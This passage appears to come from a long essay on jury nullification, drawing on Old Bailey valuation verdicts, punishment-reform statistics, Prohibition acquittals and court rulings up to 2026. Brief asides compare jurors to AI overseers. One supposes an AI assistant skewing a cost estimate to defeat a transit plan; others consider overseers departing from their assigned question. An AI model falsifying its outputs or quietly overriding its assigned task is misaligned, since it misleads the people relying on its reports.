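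The number of examples that historians can name is not a sound basis for estimating how often jurors nullify. The Syracuse prosecutions are unusual because we know the total. The government indicted 24 people and tried four before it dropped the prosecutions. But these cases all arose from one rescue, in a city famous for its opposition to slavery. An estimate for ordinary trials would need verdicts from routine cases, including all those in which jurors followed the judge's instructions.

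## Verdict statistics under the English capital code and Prohibition

The published *Proceedings* of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, cover more than 200,000 trials over about two centuries, including many routine cases. Hardly any of these trials could prove on its own that a jury had ignored its question, but comparing many of them offers a test, because Parliament changed the punishment for many crimes without changing the crimes themselves. Jurors had to decide what the defendant had done, and the judge passed sentence. If burglary stops being a hanging offence and juries then convict more accused burglars on similar evidence, some of the earlier juries must have let the death penalty influence their verdicts.

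A test of whether punishment affects verdicts works only if the offence stays the same, as the economist Randi Hjalmarsson explained in a podcast interview, Probable Causation's *Episode 31* (2020). Serious crimes usually carry heavier punishments, so if juries convict less often for one crime than another, the reason may be the punishment or something about the crime, such as how hard it is to prove. Comparing the same crime in two American states doesn't solve the problem, because the states also differ in their courts and in who sits on their juries. Hjalmarsson wanted a sudden change in the sentence for one crime in one place, and nineteenth-century London had several such changes.

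### Goods worth 99 shillings

By the early 1800s English law had more than 200 capital offences. Some thefts were capital only if the goods reached a set value, which was five shillings for secretly stealing from a shop and forty for stealing in a house. Jurors decided what the goods were worth, so they could choose whether a defendant could face hanging.

In January 1829 a widow named Mary Rice stood trial for stealing a watch and other things worth £9. The threshold for the death penalty for her offence was then £5. The Spectator reported that the judge called the value the main question for the jury. He said that people often accused juries of tampering with their consciences by setting it too low, and that he did not think they could do so here. The jury found Rice guilty of stealing goods worth £4 19s, one shilling below the threshold, and the judge "shook his head".

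The jurors had taken 81 shillings off the value, which left it one shilling below the threshold for a capital conviction. An honest valuation would be unlikely to produce that figure. The judge had asked what the goods were worth, and the jury deliberately answered whether Rice should face hanging instead. Unlike Ponting's jurors, who gave only a general verdict, Rice's jurors had to say something false about a particular fact, and anyone who used their verdict to study the price of watches would be misled. An AI assistant that skewed a cost estimate to stop a transit plan could do similar damage if other parts of the system reused the figure.

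Rice's jury convicted her and did not object to the law against theft. Green distinguishes juries that think the act should be lawful from those that object only to the penalty, and finds the second attitude typical in ordinary theft cases. Medieval juries were already adjusting the facts to save thieves from hanging. Judges mostly tolerated this because they thought it harmless.

By the seventeenth century, legal handbooks acknowledged that juries undervalued stolen goods. Theft of goods worth more than twelve pence was grand larceny, which carried the death penalty. Dalton wrote in *The Country Justice*, a manual for magistrates printed in 1690, that stealing goods worth ten shillings was still petty larceny if the jury valued them at twelve pence or less. American juries did the same. In *State v. Bennet*, an 1815 South Carolina decision, Nott conceded that it might seem absurd for jurors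 to find a value below twelve pence when every witness had sworn to a higher one. The court let such verdicts stand anyway, because what the jurist William Blackstone called "pious perjury" had gone on for so long that it had become law.

Blackstone partly excused low valuations because money had lost much of its value since Parliament set the thresholds. A jury that priced goods in the old money was arguably applying the law as Parliament had intended. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, an MP proposed in 1811 to remove this excuse by raising the 40-shilling threshold to £40, so that juries and witnesses would stop ignoring the real value. Rice's case suggests that a smaller increase had not ended the practice. The threshold had risen from 40 shillings to 100, and her jury set the value at 99.

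Court returns that an MP read to the Commons in 1818 suggest that Rice's jury was not unusual. Hansard's *Privately Stealing In Shops Bill* records that between 1805 and 1817 prosecutors charged 655 people with the capital offence of stealing from shops and similar buildings. Juries convicted 113 of them as charged and 365 of simple larceny, which did not carry the death penalty. Of 1,228 defendants charged with stealing forty shillings or more in houses, juries convicted 342 of the capital offence, and only one was hanged.

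The MP concluded that either prosecutors had wrongly brought a capital charge against those 365 people, or juries had broken their oaths out of humanity 365 times. The returns don't show which explanation is right. Some officials denied that there was much of a problem. In testimony about an earlier capital law on secret theft, reported in Hansard for 1811, London's Recorder said he had never known a jury reluctant to convict when the evidence was complete. Another city judge, the Common Serjeant, had seen reluctance, but only when the goods were worth very little. Neither statement is much evidence against undervaluing, because a jury that undervalued the goods still convicted.

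Juries did not always undervalue stolen goods when they could. Later in January 1829, The Spectator reported the case of Frederick Byrne, who was accused of stealing two watches from two houses. The first watch was worth £8, but he was convicted of stealing less than £5. The second was worth £10. His lawyer argued that its true value was under £5, but the jury convicted him on the full charge and he was sentenced to death.

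Jurors could also openly ask for mercy. In 1807 William Marsden, aged 19, and James Butler, aged 15, stood trial for stealing about 75 shillings from a house in Edmonton. The National Archives' *Proceedings of the Old Bailey* shows that the jury convicted both of the capital offence and recommended mercy because of their youth. Three one-pound notes made up most of the sum, and notes are much harder to undervalue than a watch, which may be why the jury recommended mercy instead of undervaluing what was stolen. The verdict and recommendation gave the judge an accurate answer about the theft and, separately, the jurors' opinion of the punishment.

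### Abolishing the death penalty one crime at a time

Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, used two sharp reductions in punishment to measure how much penalties affected Old Bailey juries. In 1776, the American Revolution abruptly stopped Britain from transporting convicts to its American colonies. Parliament later abolished the death penalty for one crime after another, including shoplifting in 1820, housebreaking in 1833 and rape in 1841.

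The death penalty analysis covered about 104,900 jury verdicts on 25 offences between 1803 and 1871. It compared the change in an offence's conviction rate after it stopped being capital with the change for offences whose status stayed the same, such as murder, which remained capital, and manslaughter, which never had been. Suppose the conviction rate for housebreaking rose by ten percentage points after 1833 while the rate for the comparison offences rose by three. The estimated effect of abolition would be seven points, since whatever raised the other rates, perhaps better policing, presumably raised the housebreaking rate too.

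The online appendix by Bindler and Hjalmarsson gives these average effects, after allowing for differences between the cases:

| Outcome | Change after abolition |
|---|---|
| Conviction on any charge | up 7.6 percentage points |
| Conviction on the original charge | up 15.9 points |
| Lesser charge, among those convicted | down 15.3 points |
| Jury recommendation of mercy, among those convicted | down 6.0 points |

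The rise in convictions of any kind is the least certain of the four results. By the usual calculation, a difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time if abolition had no effect. A stricter method, designed for data with few groups, puts the chance at about 11%. The other three results hold up under both methods. They also fit the stories of Rice, Marsden and Butler, since juries made less use of lesser charges and pleas for mercy once the defendant's life was no longer at stake.

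Jurors' decisions depended on the verdicts open to them. For property crimes, abolition hardly changed the chance of conviction on any charge, but it raised the chance of conviction on the original charge by 21%. Jurors had been using lesser charges to avoid a death sentence, as Rice's did. Most violent and sexual crimes had no convenient lesser version, so jurors who wanted to avoid a hanging had to acquit. For these crimes, abolition raised the chance of conviction by 37%. The American Economic Association's summary for general readers, *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018), gives a rise of 22 percentage points for all crimes, but that figure appears to apply only to violent and sexual crimes.

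For violent crimes, abolishing the death penalty raised the chance of conviction by 30 percentage points for women and 18 for men. Juries had apparently been more lenient toward women, although Parliament had prescribed the same punishment for both sexes.

The halt in transportation gives weaker support. Before the war, about three-quarters of Old Bailey cases ended in transportation, usually for seven years. During the halt, judges sent people convicted of non-capital crimes to prison or to hulks moored on the Thames, which Bindler and Hjalmarsson treat as a milder punishment. The conviction rate for these crimes rose by about five percentage points. When transportation resumed, this time to Australia, the rate fell, as expected, but by too little to rule out chance. Nearly every crime had carried transportation, so there was no good comparison group, and the war may have changed the courts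 in other ways.

### Could something other than the jury have changed?

The death-penalty comparison assumes that, without the reforms, conviction rates for the reformed crimes would have followed the same trend as those for the other crimes. It also assumes that Parliament did not time the reforms in response to other changes affecting particular crimes. Conviction rates for the two groups did move in parallel before the reforms, and the results hold when any single offence is removed from the data. Forgery may violate the timing assumption, since there was a campaign to end the death penalty for it specifically.

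A harder problem is that abolition could have changed which cases reached juries. Most prosecutions were private, so a shopkeeper who did not want a boy hanged could decline to prosecute. If such people came forward after abolition with good evidence, convictions would rise even if jurors behaved as before. Bindler and Hjalmarsson found no jump in the number of cases. They also searched the trial reports for words such as "witness", "police" and "evidence", and found no sign that the evidence had improved. Word counts are a crude measure of a case's strength, though, and they would not detect an owner who had once understated the value of his watch and now gave its true value.

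Even if the whole change came from jurors, it need not all have been nullification. Some jurors may have wanted more proof before sending a man to his death than before sending him to prison. Such a juror might sincerely believe that he was still answering the assigned question, with a stricter standard of certainty. He also had little time to examine his motives. By anecdotal accounts, Old Bailey trials lasted about eight minutes in the early 1800s, and for part of the period jurors huddled together in the courtroom to decide. The same jury also tried many cases in a row, and something other than conscience linked its verdicts. In later work on these records, which Hjalmarsson described to Probable Causation, a guilty verdict in one case made a guilty verdict in the next 7 to 14% more likely.

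The increase of about 16 points in convictions on the original charge is strong evidence that jurors' answers about what happened depended on the consequences. It doesn't measure the nullification rate, because it includes some honest caution and misses jurors who would also have bent the facts to spare a defendant from transportation. Experimenters have tested this with mock juries, whose verdicts send nobody to prison. People who run an amplification system could test their overseers much more directly than historians can test past jurors, by asking the same factual question with different consequences attached and checking whether the answers change.

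### Prohibition and the 60% claim

The United States banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Of 8,078 federal liquor trials in 1929–30, 26% ended in acquittal. In one district the acquittal rate was 60%, which is probably the source of the common claim that juries nullified Prohibition up to 60% of the time. These statistics come from a 1966 book by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, who called Prohibition an intense jury revolt. *Real Heroes*, a tribute by the free-market foundation FEE to jurors who refused to convict, repeats them. It calls the district the "Second District of New York", but New York's four federal districts are named after points of the compass, so it is unclear which court this was.

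The source does not support the claim. As the claim was repeated, one district's rate came to be presented as the country's, and acquittals as nullifications. Even if all of the roughly 2,100 acquittals had been protests against Prohibition, juries would have nullified by acquittal in 26% of trials. The true share must have been lower, because some defendants were surely innocent or faced weak evidence. Hung juries would add to the total, though some will have honestly disagreed about the evidence.

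It is also hard to say whether 26% was high. Between 1715 and 1900, about 32% of Old Bailey defendants escaped conviction altogether, while in some of the modern jury data that Hjalmarsson has studied, the conviction rate approaches 90%. Other crimes tried in the same federal courts in the same years would be a better comparison. But smuggling whisky and robbing a post office require different kinds of proof, so this comparison would bring back the problem that the Old Bailey study was designed to avoid.

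FEE also describes the 1929 trial of George Beven, in which the main exhibit against him was a pint of liquor. The jurors drank it during their deliberations, explained that they had needed to find out whether it was alcoholic, and acquitted him. The acquittal is hard to classify because they may have been mocking the law or may just have wanted a drink.

### Cases that never reached a jury

Trial statistics also leave out defendants who pleaded guilty, as most people charged with federal liquor offences did, often in return for a small fine. If, for example, 900 of 1,000 defendants plead guilty and juries acquit 26 of the other 100, the acquittal rate is 26% of trials but 2.6% of cases. If prosecutors then offer smaller fines and only the 50 defendants with the best chances go to trial, juries might acquit 20 of them, or 40%, even though jurors' views on alcohol haven't changed. A high acquittal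 rate in a district may therefore reflect jurors who defied the law or prosecutors who settled all but their weakest cases.

Prosecutors' choices can also hide the influence of juries. If they expect an acquittal, they can drop the case, as they did in Syracuse after the first four rescue trials, or offer a deal so good that the defendant takes it. Jurors' hostility to the law then lowers the acquittal rate. Prosecutors may also have scruples of their own. Hjalmarsson cites David Bjerk's research on American "three strikes" laws, which impose very long sentences on repeat offenders. Bjerk found that prosecutors were almost twice as likely to reduce a felony arrest to a misdemeanour charge when such a law would otherwise have applied.

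In England, victims often made this choice before any official was involved. The MP who read out the theft returns in 1818 also said he believed that people committed fraudulent bankruptcy, a capital crime, many times a year, but the courts had recorded only four capital convictions for it in 85 years. Creditors would rather let a fraud go than see the culprit hang, so someone who saw only the trial records would think that almost nobody committed the crime. London's bankers had set up a committee to prosecute forgers so that no individual's pity could prevent a prosecution, but another speaker in the debate said that even this had failed.

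## Court rulings on telling jurors about their power

Judges in the United States, England and Canada accept that a jury can acquit against the law, but they instruct jurors to follow the law and stop lawyers from mentioning this power. Modern courts prefer that jurors think of it for themselves, as Mary Rice's jurors had to. Nobody told them that they could value £9 of stolen goods at one shilling below the hanging limit.

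Critics of this compromise can argue either that courts should explain the power to jurors if it is worth keeping, or that it should be abolished if it is too dangerous to explain. The fullest arguments about the compromise come from two judges who heard the same American appeal in 1972.

### How American judges stopped telling jurors

Early American judges sometimes told jurors about their power. In *State of Georgia v. Brailsford, et al*, a 1794 civil case in the Supreme Court, Chief Justice John Jay told the jury that judges were presumably better at deciding questions of law, but that jurors still had a right "to judge of both" law and fact.

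A century later the Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Sparf*. Prosecutors had accused three seamen, including Herman Sparf and Hans Hansen, of murdering Maurice Fitzgerald at sea. Murder, unlike manslaughter, carried the death penalty. The trial judge told the jurors that nothing in the evidence could support a manslaughter verdict, which left them with murder or acquittal. The majority approved this instruction. Justice Harlan wrote that jurors must take the law from the court, because otherwise the judge would do little more than keep order while untrained people decided cases by whatever legal principles they preferred. He also doubted that Jay had held the opinion attributed to him in the report of the 1794 case.

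Justices Gray and Shiras dissented in *Sparf & Hansen v. U S*. Gray thought the trial judge had failed to leave a question of life or death to the jury, as the Constitution required. Old Bailey juries had usually avoided a hanging by convicting the defendant of a lesser crime. After *Sparf*, a federal judge could take that option away from jurors whenever no evidence supported the lesser charge.

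The question arose again during the Vietnam War, when protesters admitted what they had done and hoped that juries would agree with their reasons. On 17 May 1968, nine people took about 378 files from a military draft office in Catonsville, Maryland, and burned them in the car park with home-made napalm. They asked the trial judge to tell the jury that it could acquit them even if they were clearly guilty, or at least to let their lawyer say so. The judge refused, and the Fourth Circuit upheld the convictions in *United States v. Moylan* (1969).

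Judge Sobeloff, who wrote the opinion, called the jury's power to acquit "undisputed". He thought it had to exist as long as juries gave general verdicts, since courts cannot search jurors' minds, and he credited it with strengthening the freedom of the press in Zenger's case. But he objected to encouraging jurors to use it, because jurors told they may follow their consciences might follow their prejudices instead, and nobody can check which they did.

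Sobeloff also rejected the protesters' claim that a good motive excused them. He asked whether a good motive would equally excuse someone who broke the law because they thought the government was not fighting the war hard enough. This is a good argument against a legal defence, which would have to cover both cases, but a weaker one against the jury's power to acquit, because an acquittal sets no precedent and the next jury can convict.

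### Leventhal's reasons for silence

In March 1969, nine protesters broke into the Washington offices of Dow Chemical, threw papers into the street and spilled a liquid that looked like blood. The group, all but one of whom had links to a religious order, had invited journalists to watch. At the trial, the judge stopped one defendant from talking about Vietnam because the war was "not an issue in this case", and a fight broke out in the courtroom.

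Seven of them appealed, and in *United States v. Dougherty* (1972) the D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial because the defendants should have been allowed to represent themselves. Judge Harold Leventhal then explained why jurors at the new trial should still not hear about nullification.

Leventhal expected jurors to use their power to nullify more often if they were told about it. Drivers often do 70 or 75 miles an hour where the limit is 60, and everyone understands that the authorities allow some margin. He doubted that speeds would stay the same if the sign told people to drive as fast as they thought appropriate. But the protesters' jury would still have heard the law on damaging property, so a closer comparison would be a sign that gave the limit and added that the police ignore anyone under 75. That sign would probably raise speeds too, though by less. Psychologists have since measured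 the equivalent effect with mock juries.

Leventhal's more original argument was that jurors who aren't told about their power will defy the judge only if they feel strongly enough to think of it themselves and go against the instructions they have just heard. He quoted a test under which a rule is binding if people need a "damn good reason" to break it, rather than just a reason. On this view, an instruction can be worth giving even if the person giving it hopes that jurors will occasionally disobey it. The same could be true of an instruction to an AI overseer if the designers wanted the overseer to depart from the assigned question only in extreme cases.

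The filter's weakness is that it tests how strongly jurors feel, regardless of what they feel strongly about. The jurors in Sumner who acquitted Emmett Till's killers presumably felt strongly enough to pass it.

Leventhal denied that courts were deceiving anyone. He wrote that jurors learn about their power from novels, films, newspapers and conversation, and that they can pick up hints from the judge, who tells them they must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt but never explicitly says they must convict. Surveys can test whether jurors know about their power. The judge's hint seems too faint to rely on, since a juror would have to notice that the judge never said "must" about convicting. Leventhal accepted that some jurors might feel bound to convict when they need not, but he thought this a smaller danger than removing the restraint.

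He had two further reasons for not openly inviting jurors to disregard the law. Federal juries had to be unanimous. Twelve people already find it hard to agree on what happened, and many juries would hang if they also had to agree on what the law should be. An invitation would also put a heavy burden on people who had not volunteered, because a juror who returned an unpopular verdict could no longer tell the neighbours that he was only following the judge's instructions.

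The second of these reasons is stronger than it may look. An excuse of this kind can protect an honest verdict from the sort of pressure that neighbours and customers put on libel jurors in the 1770s. But a juror who has convicted someone he thought should go free can also comfort himself with it, and Leventhal did not consider that drawback.

The D.C. Circuit had little evidence from places that had tried telling jurors about their power. Leventhal cited a 1931 national commission, which found that satisfaction with criminal juries was highest in places that kept them closest to questions of fact. Those places may have differed in many other ways, and the finding does not measure how often juries elsewhere went wrong.

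### Bazelon's dissent

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed that the protesters should have a new trial, but he wanted the next jury to hear about its power to nullify. He wrote that if the judge would not explain this power, the defendants should at least be able to argue for nullification. He called the majority's position a "deliberate lack of candor".

Bazelon saw that Leventhal's case depended on a prediction about jurors, and that neither of them had any data. He thought the opposite prediction was more plausible, because a prejudiced juror will ignore the judge without permission, while a conscientious one will obey an instruction to apply the law strictly. If he was right, not telling jurors about their power keeps it from the people who would use it most carefully.

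Bazelon's argument is persuasive about individual jurors but less so about a jury, because a prejudiced juror needs the others to agree to acquit. If the judge had told the jury about its power, that juror could quote the judge to those who were hesitating. Bazelon did not consider this, and the instruction he wanted might help prejudiced jurors too.

Bazelon also pointed out an inconsistency in the majority opinion. If knowing about nullification makes jurors dangerous, courts should keep anyone who knows about it off the jury, but Leventhal took comfort in the belief that most jurors already know. If it is good for them to know, Bazelon argued, the judge should tell them instead of leaving it to chance whether somebody on the jury is well read. Leventhal more or less conceded the point when he wrote that logic is not always the best guide in government. His main argument was that the existing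 arrangement had worked reasonably well and nobody could be sure what would happen if courts changed it.

Bazelon also argued that the instruction would not help bigoted jurors convict someone out of prejudice, because it would mention only acquittal. He blamed the jurors' values for acquittals like those of men who had lynched Black people, and thought public disgust at such verdicts had helped bring about civil rights laws. That may be true, but it is little consolation to the families of people killed before the laws changed.

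Bazelon's last argument was about what the rest of society learns from juries. Lawmakers had learned from acquittals under the Fugitive Slave Act and Prohibition what people thought of those laws, and he did not want to drive such verdicts "underground". But an instruction would not have made the verdicts easier to interpret. A jury that knew its power would still say only "not guilty", and somebody would have to ask the jurors why they had refused to convict.

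Bazelon accepted that even a jury that knew about its power to nullify might well have convicted the Dow protesters. They did not object to the law against damaging property, unlike the rescuers in Syracuse, who had broken the law they hated.

### Juror No. 5

Judges cannot punish a juror for a verdict, but American judges can sometimes remove a juror before the verdict. The Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Thomas* (1997) shows how hard it is to do this fairly.

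The case began with a drugs trial in northern New York. Prosecutors tried to keep one man off the jury, saying he had not made eye contact with them. He was the only Black prospective juror left and all the defendants were Black, so the judge kept him, and he became Juror No. 5. After several weeks, six other jurors complained that he squeaked his shoe on the floor, rustled cough-drop wrappers and slapped his leg when he agreed with the defence. Once deliberations began, he voted not guilty every time, and another juror sent the judge a note blaming him for the deadlock.

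The judge interviewed all the jurors in private, and their accounts of Juror No. 5 conflicted. One juror said that he favoured acquittal because the defendants were his "people". Two said he believed the defendants had dealt drugs out of economic need. But several described him arguing from the evidence, and four remembered him calling it insufficient or unreliable. Juror No. 5 told the judge that he needed "substantive evidence" of guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge decided that Juror No. 5 would never convict these defendants, whatever the evidence, and removed him. The other eleven then found most of the defendants guilty of at least one charge.

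The appeal court agreed with the trial judge that courts may not allow nullification when they have the authority to prevent it, and held that judges have a duty to act on reports of it. But it threw out the convictions, because once deliberations have started, a judge may remove a juror for refusing to apply the law only if it is clear beyond doubt that the juror is not simply unpersuaded by the prosecution. The accounts of Juror No. 5 left open the possibility that this juror was unpersuaded.

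A judge can seldom reach such certainty, because the obvious way is to question jurors closely about their reasons, and the Second Circuit would not allow that. Jurors must be able to say what they think of a witness or defendant without worrying that anyone outside will hear of it, and they would argue less freely if they expected the judge to question them afterwards.

A judge in this position can err by keeping a juror who means to nullify, which will probably hang the jury and force a new trial, or by removing a juror who honestly doubts the evidence, which leaves the verdict to jurors who already agree with each other. The second mistake is worse because it takes away the protection that unanimity gives an innocent defendant, and the court was right to set its rule accordingly. Juror No. 5 may well have both distrusted the witnesses and sympathised with the defendants, in which case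 questioning could not have placed him in only one group.

The outcome is different when a juror explains herself. In an earlier case, which the Second Circuit cited with approval, a juror wrote to the judge that her religious beliefs would not let her live with a guilty verdict. She also thought that someone cleverer had led the defendants into the crime, although the judge had told the jury that entrapment was not an issue. The judge removed her over this open refusal, the remaining eleven jurors convicted, and the appeal court upheld the result. She would probably have stayed on the jury if she had said only that she found the witnesses unconvincing.

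The Second Circuit's *United States v. Spruill* (2015) concerned another juror who had held out against the rest. The court held that the strict test did not apply because nullification was not the issue and because the defence had itself recommended removing the juror.

People who run a system of AI overseers do not have to protect the secrecy of jury deliberations, so they can ask as many questions as they like. They would still face the problem of Juror No. 5. They might also act on a suspicion more readily than a judge, since replacing an overseer is much easier than holding a new trial. If they replaced every overseer that openly objected, they would be left with those that agreed and those that had kept their objections to themselves.

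### England and Canada

English judges have spoken more warmly about the jury's power. When the House of Lords ruled in *Wang* that no judge may order a conviction, Lord Bingham remarked that the public had welcomed some famous acquittals as much as it had resented them. Besides Ponting's, he named those of Michael Randle and Pat Pottle, two peace activists who helped the Soviet double agent George Blake escape from prison and reach Russia, and later wrote a book about it. According to Weatherby and Hammad, the judge told the jury that the men had no legal defence, the men argued that it was oppressive to try them 26 years after the event, and the jury acquitted. Lord Bingham thought that Parliament could deal with such verdicts if they became a significant problem.

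In 2001, after reviewing the criminal courts, Sir Robin Auld recommended a declaration that juries have no right to acquit in defiance of the law or in disregard of the evidence. Parliament never enacted it. Juries would still have had the power to acquit in this way, because they would still have given general verdicts and acquittals would still have been final. The declaration would mainly have affected what judges and lawyers could say.

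In 2024 Mr Justice Saini, a High Court judge, considered the limits on what other people can tell jurors. On the morning of 27 March 2023, Trudi Warner, a retired social worker, stood outside Inner London Crown Court as jurors arrived for a trial of climate protesters. She held a placard telling them that they had "an absolute right to acquit a defendant according to your conscience". The next day the trial judge told the jury that people with such signs were wrong about the law, and that jurors who were sure of guilt on the evidence had to convict. The Solicitor General, a government law officer, asked the High Court for permission to prosecute Warner for contempt.

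Saini refused. He had watched the CCTV recording, which showed Warner standing by a wall without speaking to any juror, and he described her as "a human billboard". She had told jurors about a choice open to them without urging them to make it. A plaque at the Old Bailey, in honour of Penn's jury, gives passing jurors much the same information. The trial judge could address any risk with a short instruction, and had done so.

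Lawyers on both sides of Warner's case agreed that nobody taking part in a trial may tell the jury about its power to nullify or invite jurors to use it. Saini described this ban as the common law's way of reconciling the power with the juror's oath. Warner could therefore lawfully display the placard outside the court, but a barrister inside could not say the same thing to the jury. English courts take the ban seriously, and in 2026 the barrister Rajiv Menon faced a contempt case over a speech to a jury.

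The arrangement is easier to defend than it sounds. A juror who passes a placard can ignore it, but if a barrister said the same words in court and the judge stayed silent, they would sound like part of the law. But the arrangement also makes what jurors know depend on which door they use and who is standing outside.

Canada's leading case, *R v Krieger* (2006), suggests that some jurors do not know they have the power to refuse to apply the law. Grant Krieger grew cannabis to treat his multiple sclerosis and supplied it to other sick people. The judge directed the jury to convict him. Two jurors asked to be excused because they could not in good conscience take part, but the judge refused, and the jury convicted. Canada's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had taken the verdict away from the jury. It held that juries have no right to refuse to apply the law but do have the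 power to do so.

Those two jurors are a problem for Leventhal's argument. He expected jurors to act on their own initiative when they felt strongly about the values in a case, as these two did. Yet they evidently thought they had to either convict or leave. The case was extreme, since the judge had ordered a conviction outright, but the two jurors had not learned from general culture that they could acquit.

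In 1988 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to let lawyers tell jurors that they could ignore the law. A lawyer for Henry Morgentaler, a doctor on trial for performing abortions, had told the jury that it need not apply a law it thought bad. Chief Justice Dickson replied that a lawyer could also tell a racist jury that it need not apply the law of murder to a white man who had killed a Black man.

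### Maryland and New Hampshire

In *Moylan* (1969), the Fourth Circuit counted two states, Maryland and Indiana, that still allowed jurors to be told they could disregard the judge's view of the law. In Indiana, a nineteenth-century ruling had already held that judges had no duty to undercut their own instructions.

Maryland's constitution still makes jurors in criminal trials "the Judges of Law, as well as of fact". For much of the twentieth century, judges there told juries that all their instructions on the law were only advice, including those on the presumption of innocence and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A jury was therefore apparently free to ignore the rules that protect defendants. In 1980 the state's highest court limited the jury's power to decide the law to real disputes about how the law defines a crime. In *Unger v. State* (2012) it allowed people convicted under the old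 instructions to challenge their convictions, and nearly 200 prisoners, many of them elderly, eventually went free.

Bazelon claimed that an instruction would not put defendants at risk, but he had in mind one that mentioned only acquittal. Maryland's instruction told jurors that they could judge the law, without limiting this to acquittal, and the courts later concluded that it had endangered defendants. The wording of an instruction matters at least as much as the decision to give one.

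The wording of a 2012 New Hampshire statute caused similar trouble. It requires judges to let the defence inform the jury of its right to judge the facts and how the law applies to them. Many supporters of nullification took this as permission to argue for it. Rich Paul, an activist convicted of selling drugs, argued on appeal that the judge's instructions had undercut the new right. The state's supreme court upheld his convictions in *State v. Paul* (2014). It held that the statute describes the jury's ordinary role of finding the facts and applying the law to them, and creates no right to a nullification instruction.

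The court's reading fits the statute's wording, even if some of the statute's sponsors had hoped for more. New Hampshire jurors get a slightly broader hint than the one Leventhal described. Under the state's usual instruction, they "must" acquit if the prosecution has not proved its case and "should" convict if it has.

### The House inquiry of October 2026

In October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, announced an investigation of two Washington groups, Harriet's Wildest Dreams and Free DC, over trainings called the Juror Information Project. Crozier and Deese (2026) reported in *House GOP investigates DC jury nullification trainings by leftists* that the committee had asked the activists for documents. The Washington Examiner's *Inside the leftist network working to sabotage Trump's DC prosecutions* counted five workshops by Harriet's Wildest Dreams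 in 2025 and described a movement that wanted to derail prosecutions without breaking the law.

Comer accused the groups of wanting jurors to decide cases based on personal beliefs and activist agendas instead of the law and the facts. Organisations in Washington replied that official investigations have become a way to intimidate civil society groups (Fulton, 2026, *House Oversight Chair Is Using His Power to Investigate DC Organizers*).

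Both sides were also arguing about a series of grand juries in Washington that had declined to charge people arrested for allegedly assaulting federal officers. The activists took the refusals as a sign of success. Lynch's *Flummoxed Republicans investigate why DC juries don't trust Trump*, which is hostile to the inquiry, repeats a more careful point from the Washington Sun that the jurors may have objected to the charges or thought the evidence too weak. Repeated refusals are unusual because a grand jury needs much less evidence than a trial jury does, but a series of weak cases could also explain them.

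In *You Have This Superpower*, legal commentator Turley (2026) argues against the trainings. The title comes from reported training material in which Qiana Johnson, since elected clerk of a Maryland county court, told residents about their power to nullify. Turley thinks such campaigns encourage people to lie when they swear to follow the law and put aside their biases. He accepts that advocating nullification is not a crime, believes the First Amendment protects it, and considers it a legitimate concern that investigations like Comer's could chill free speech. However, courts can penalise lawyers for urging a jury to nullify.

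The charge of lying is fair against someone who takes the oath already intending to break it, but not against a juror who swears in good faith and finds at the end of the trial that she cannot bring herself to convict. The committee's most serious allegation is that another group, Freedom Trainers, told trainees not to "signal the agenda". American judges may properly ask people during jury selection whether they will apply the law, but as *Thomas* shows, they can do little once deliberations begin. If the allegation is true, the training helped people conceal their intentions when asked that question, which Warner's placard did not do.

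A workshop that only explains the power is harder to object to on Leventhal's reasoning, because he was content for jurors to learn of it from conversation and the press. But he expected jurors to recognise an exceptional case for themselves, and a campaign aimed at particular prosecutions may partly make that judgment for them in advance.

Support for telling jurors more comes from libertarians as well as the left. In *The Conscience of the Courtroom*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Fox (2026) argues that the framers of the Constitution made the jury a check on prosecutors and that modern courts have quietly taken this power away. Jay's words in 1794 give some support to the claim about the framers. The claim about modern courts goes too far, because an American acquittal is still final. Courts have restricted what jurors hear about their power, and *Sparf* did so openly, after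 a long argument between the justices.

In England, Weatherby and Hammad object mainly to the ban on lawyers' speeches. They argue that it has no legal foundation, that it played no part in the famous old cases, and that jurors should receive full directions. Hamilton did appeal to the consciences of Zenger's jurors, but other famous advocates, such as William Owen's lawyer, were more cautious. Warner's own lawyers also accepted the ban. Because nobody in that case disputed it, Saini did not have to hear arguments about whether it was justified, so Weatherby and Hammad are freer to challenge the ban than they might otherwise be.

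### When a role allows its rules to be broken

Leventhal took the phrase "damn good reason" from Mortimer Kadish, a philosopher, and his brother Sanford, a scholar of criminal law. In *Discretion to Disobey* (1973), they tried to explain how someone can have a real duty to follow a rule and still sometimes act properly within their role by breaking it.

Kadish and Kadish distinguished between ordinary discretion and departing from a rule. A judge who may sentence a thief to anything from two to five years breaks no rule by choosing three. Ponting's jurors, however, acquitted him although the judge's instruction supported only a conviction. Kadish and Kadish thought that some roles, which they called recourse roles, allow such departures. A recourse role has ends, which for a jury include a just verdict, and rules about how to pursue them, such as taking the law from the judge. The person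 in the role may depart from a rule when following it would defeat those ends.

The duty to follow instructions is still a reason to convict, so a juror who thinks an acquittal would be only slightly fairer should convict. Only a juror who thinks a conviction would be seriously unjust has enough reason to refuse. This is a more demanding form of Leventhal's filter, since it depends on how good the juror's reason is as well as how strongly the juror feels.

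It is difficult to decide which roles permit people to depart from their rules. Kadish and Kadish looked at how the legal system treats such departures. Courts let acquittals against the law stand, do not punish the jurors, and sometimes praise them, which suggests that the system accepts what they did. The Second Circuit drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It held that jurors have the power to acquit against the law but no right to do so, and that jury secrecy exists mainly for purposes other than protecting such acquittals. The law can protect conduct without permitting it, as when a rule against searching homes without a warrant lets some thieves keep what they stole.

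The theory therefore fits some courts better than others. Lord Bingham came close to treating conscientious acquittals as part of a jury's purpose, while the American judges in *Thomas* saw them as breaches of duty that courts could not always prevent. The English Court of Appeal moved towards the American view in 2026, when it found a juror's freedom to acquit on conscience incompatible with the juror's oath.

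An AI assistant that compares the costs of two transit plans also has a rule, to answer only about cost, and a purpose, to help someone choose the better plan. If it thinks cost is the wrong question, Kadish and Kadish's reasoning might justify an open refusal. A false figure would be much harder to justify, because it would mislead the person the assistant is meant to help.

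## The Filton trials of 2026: one raid before four juries

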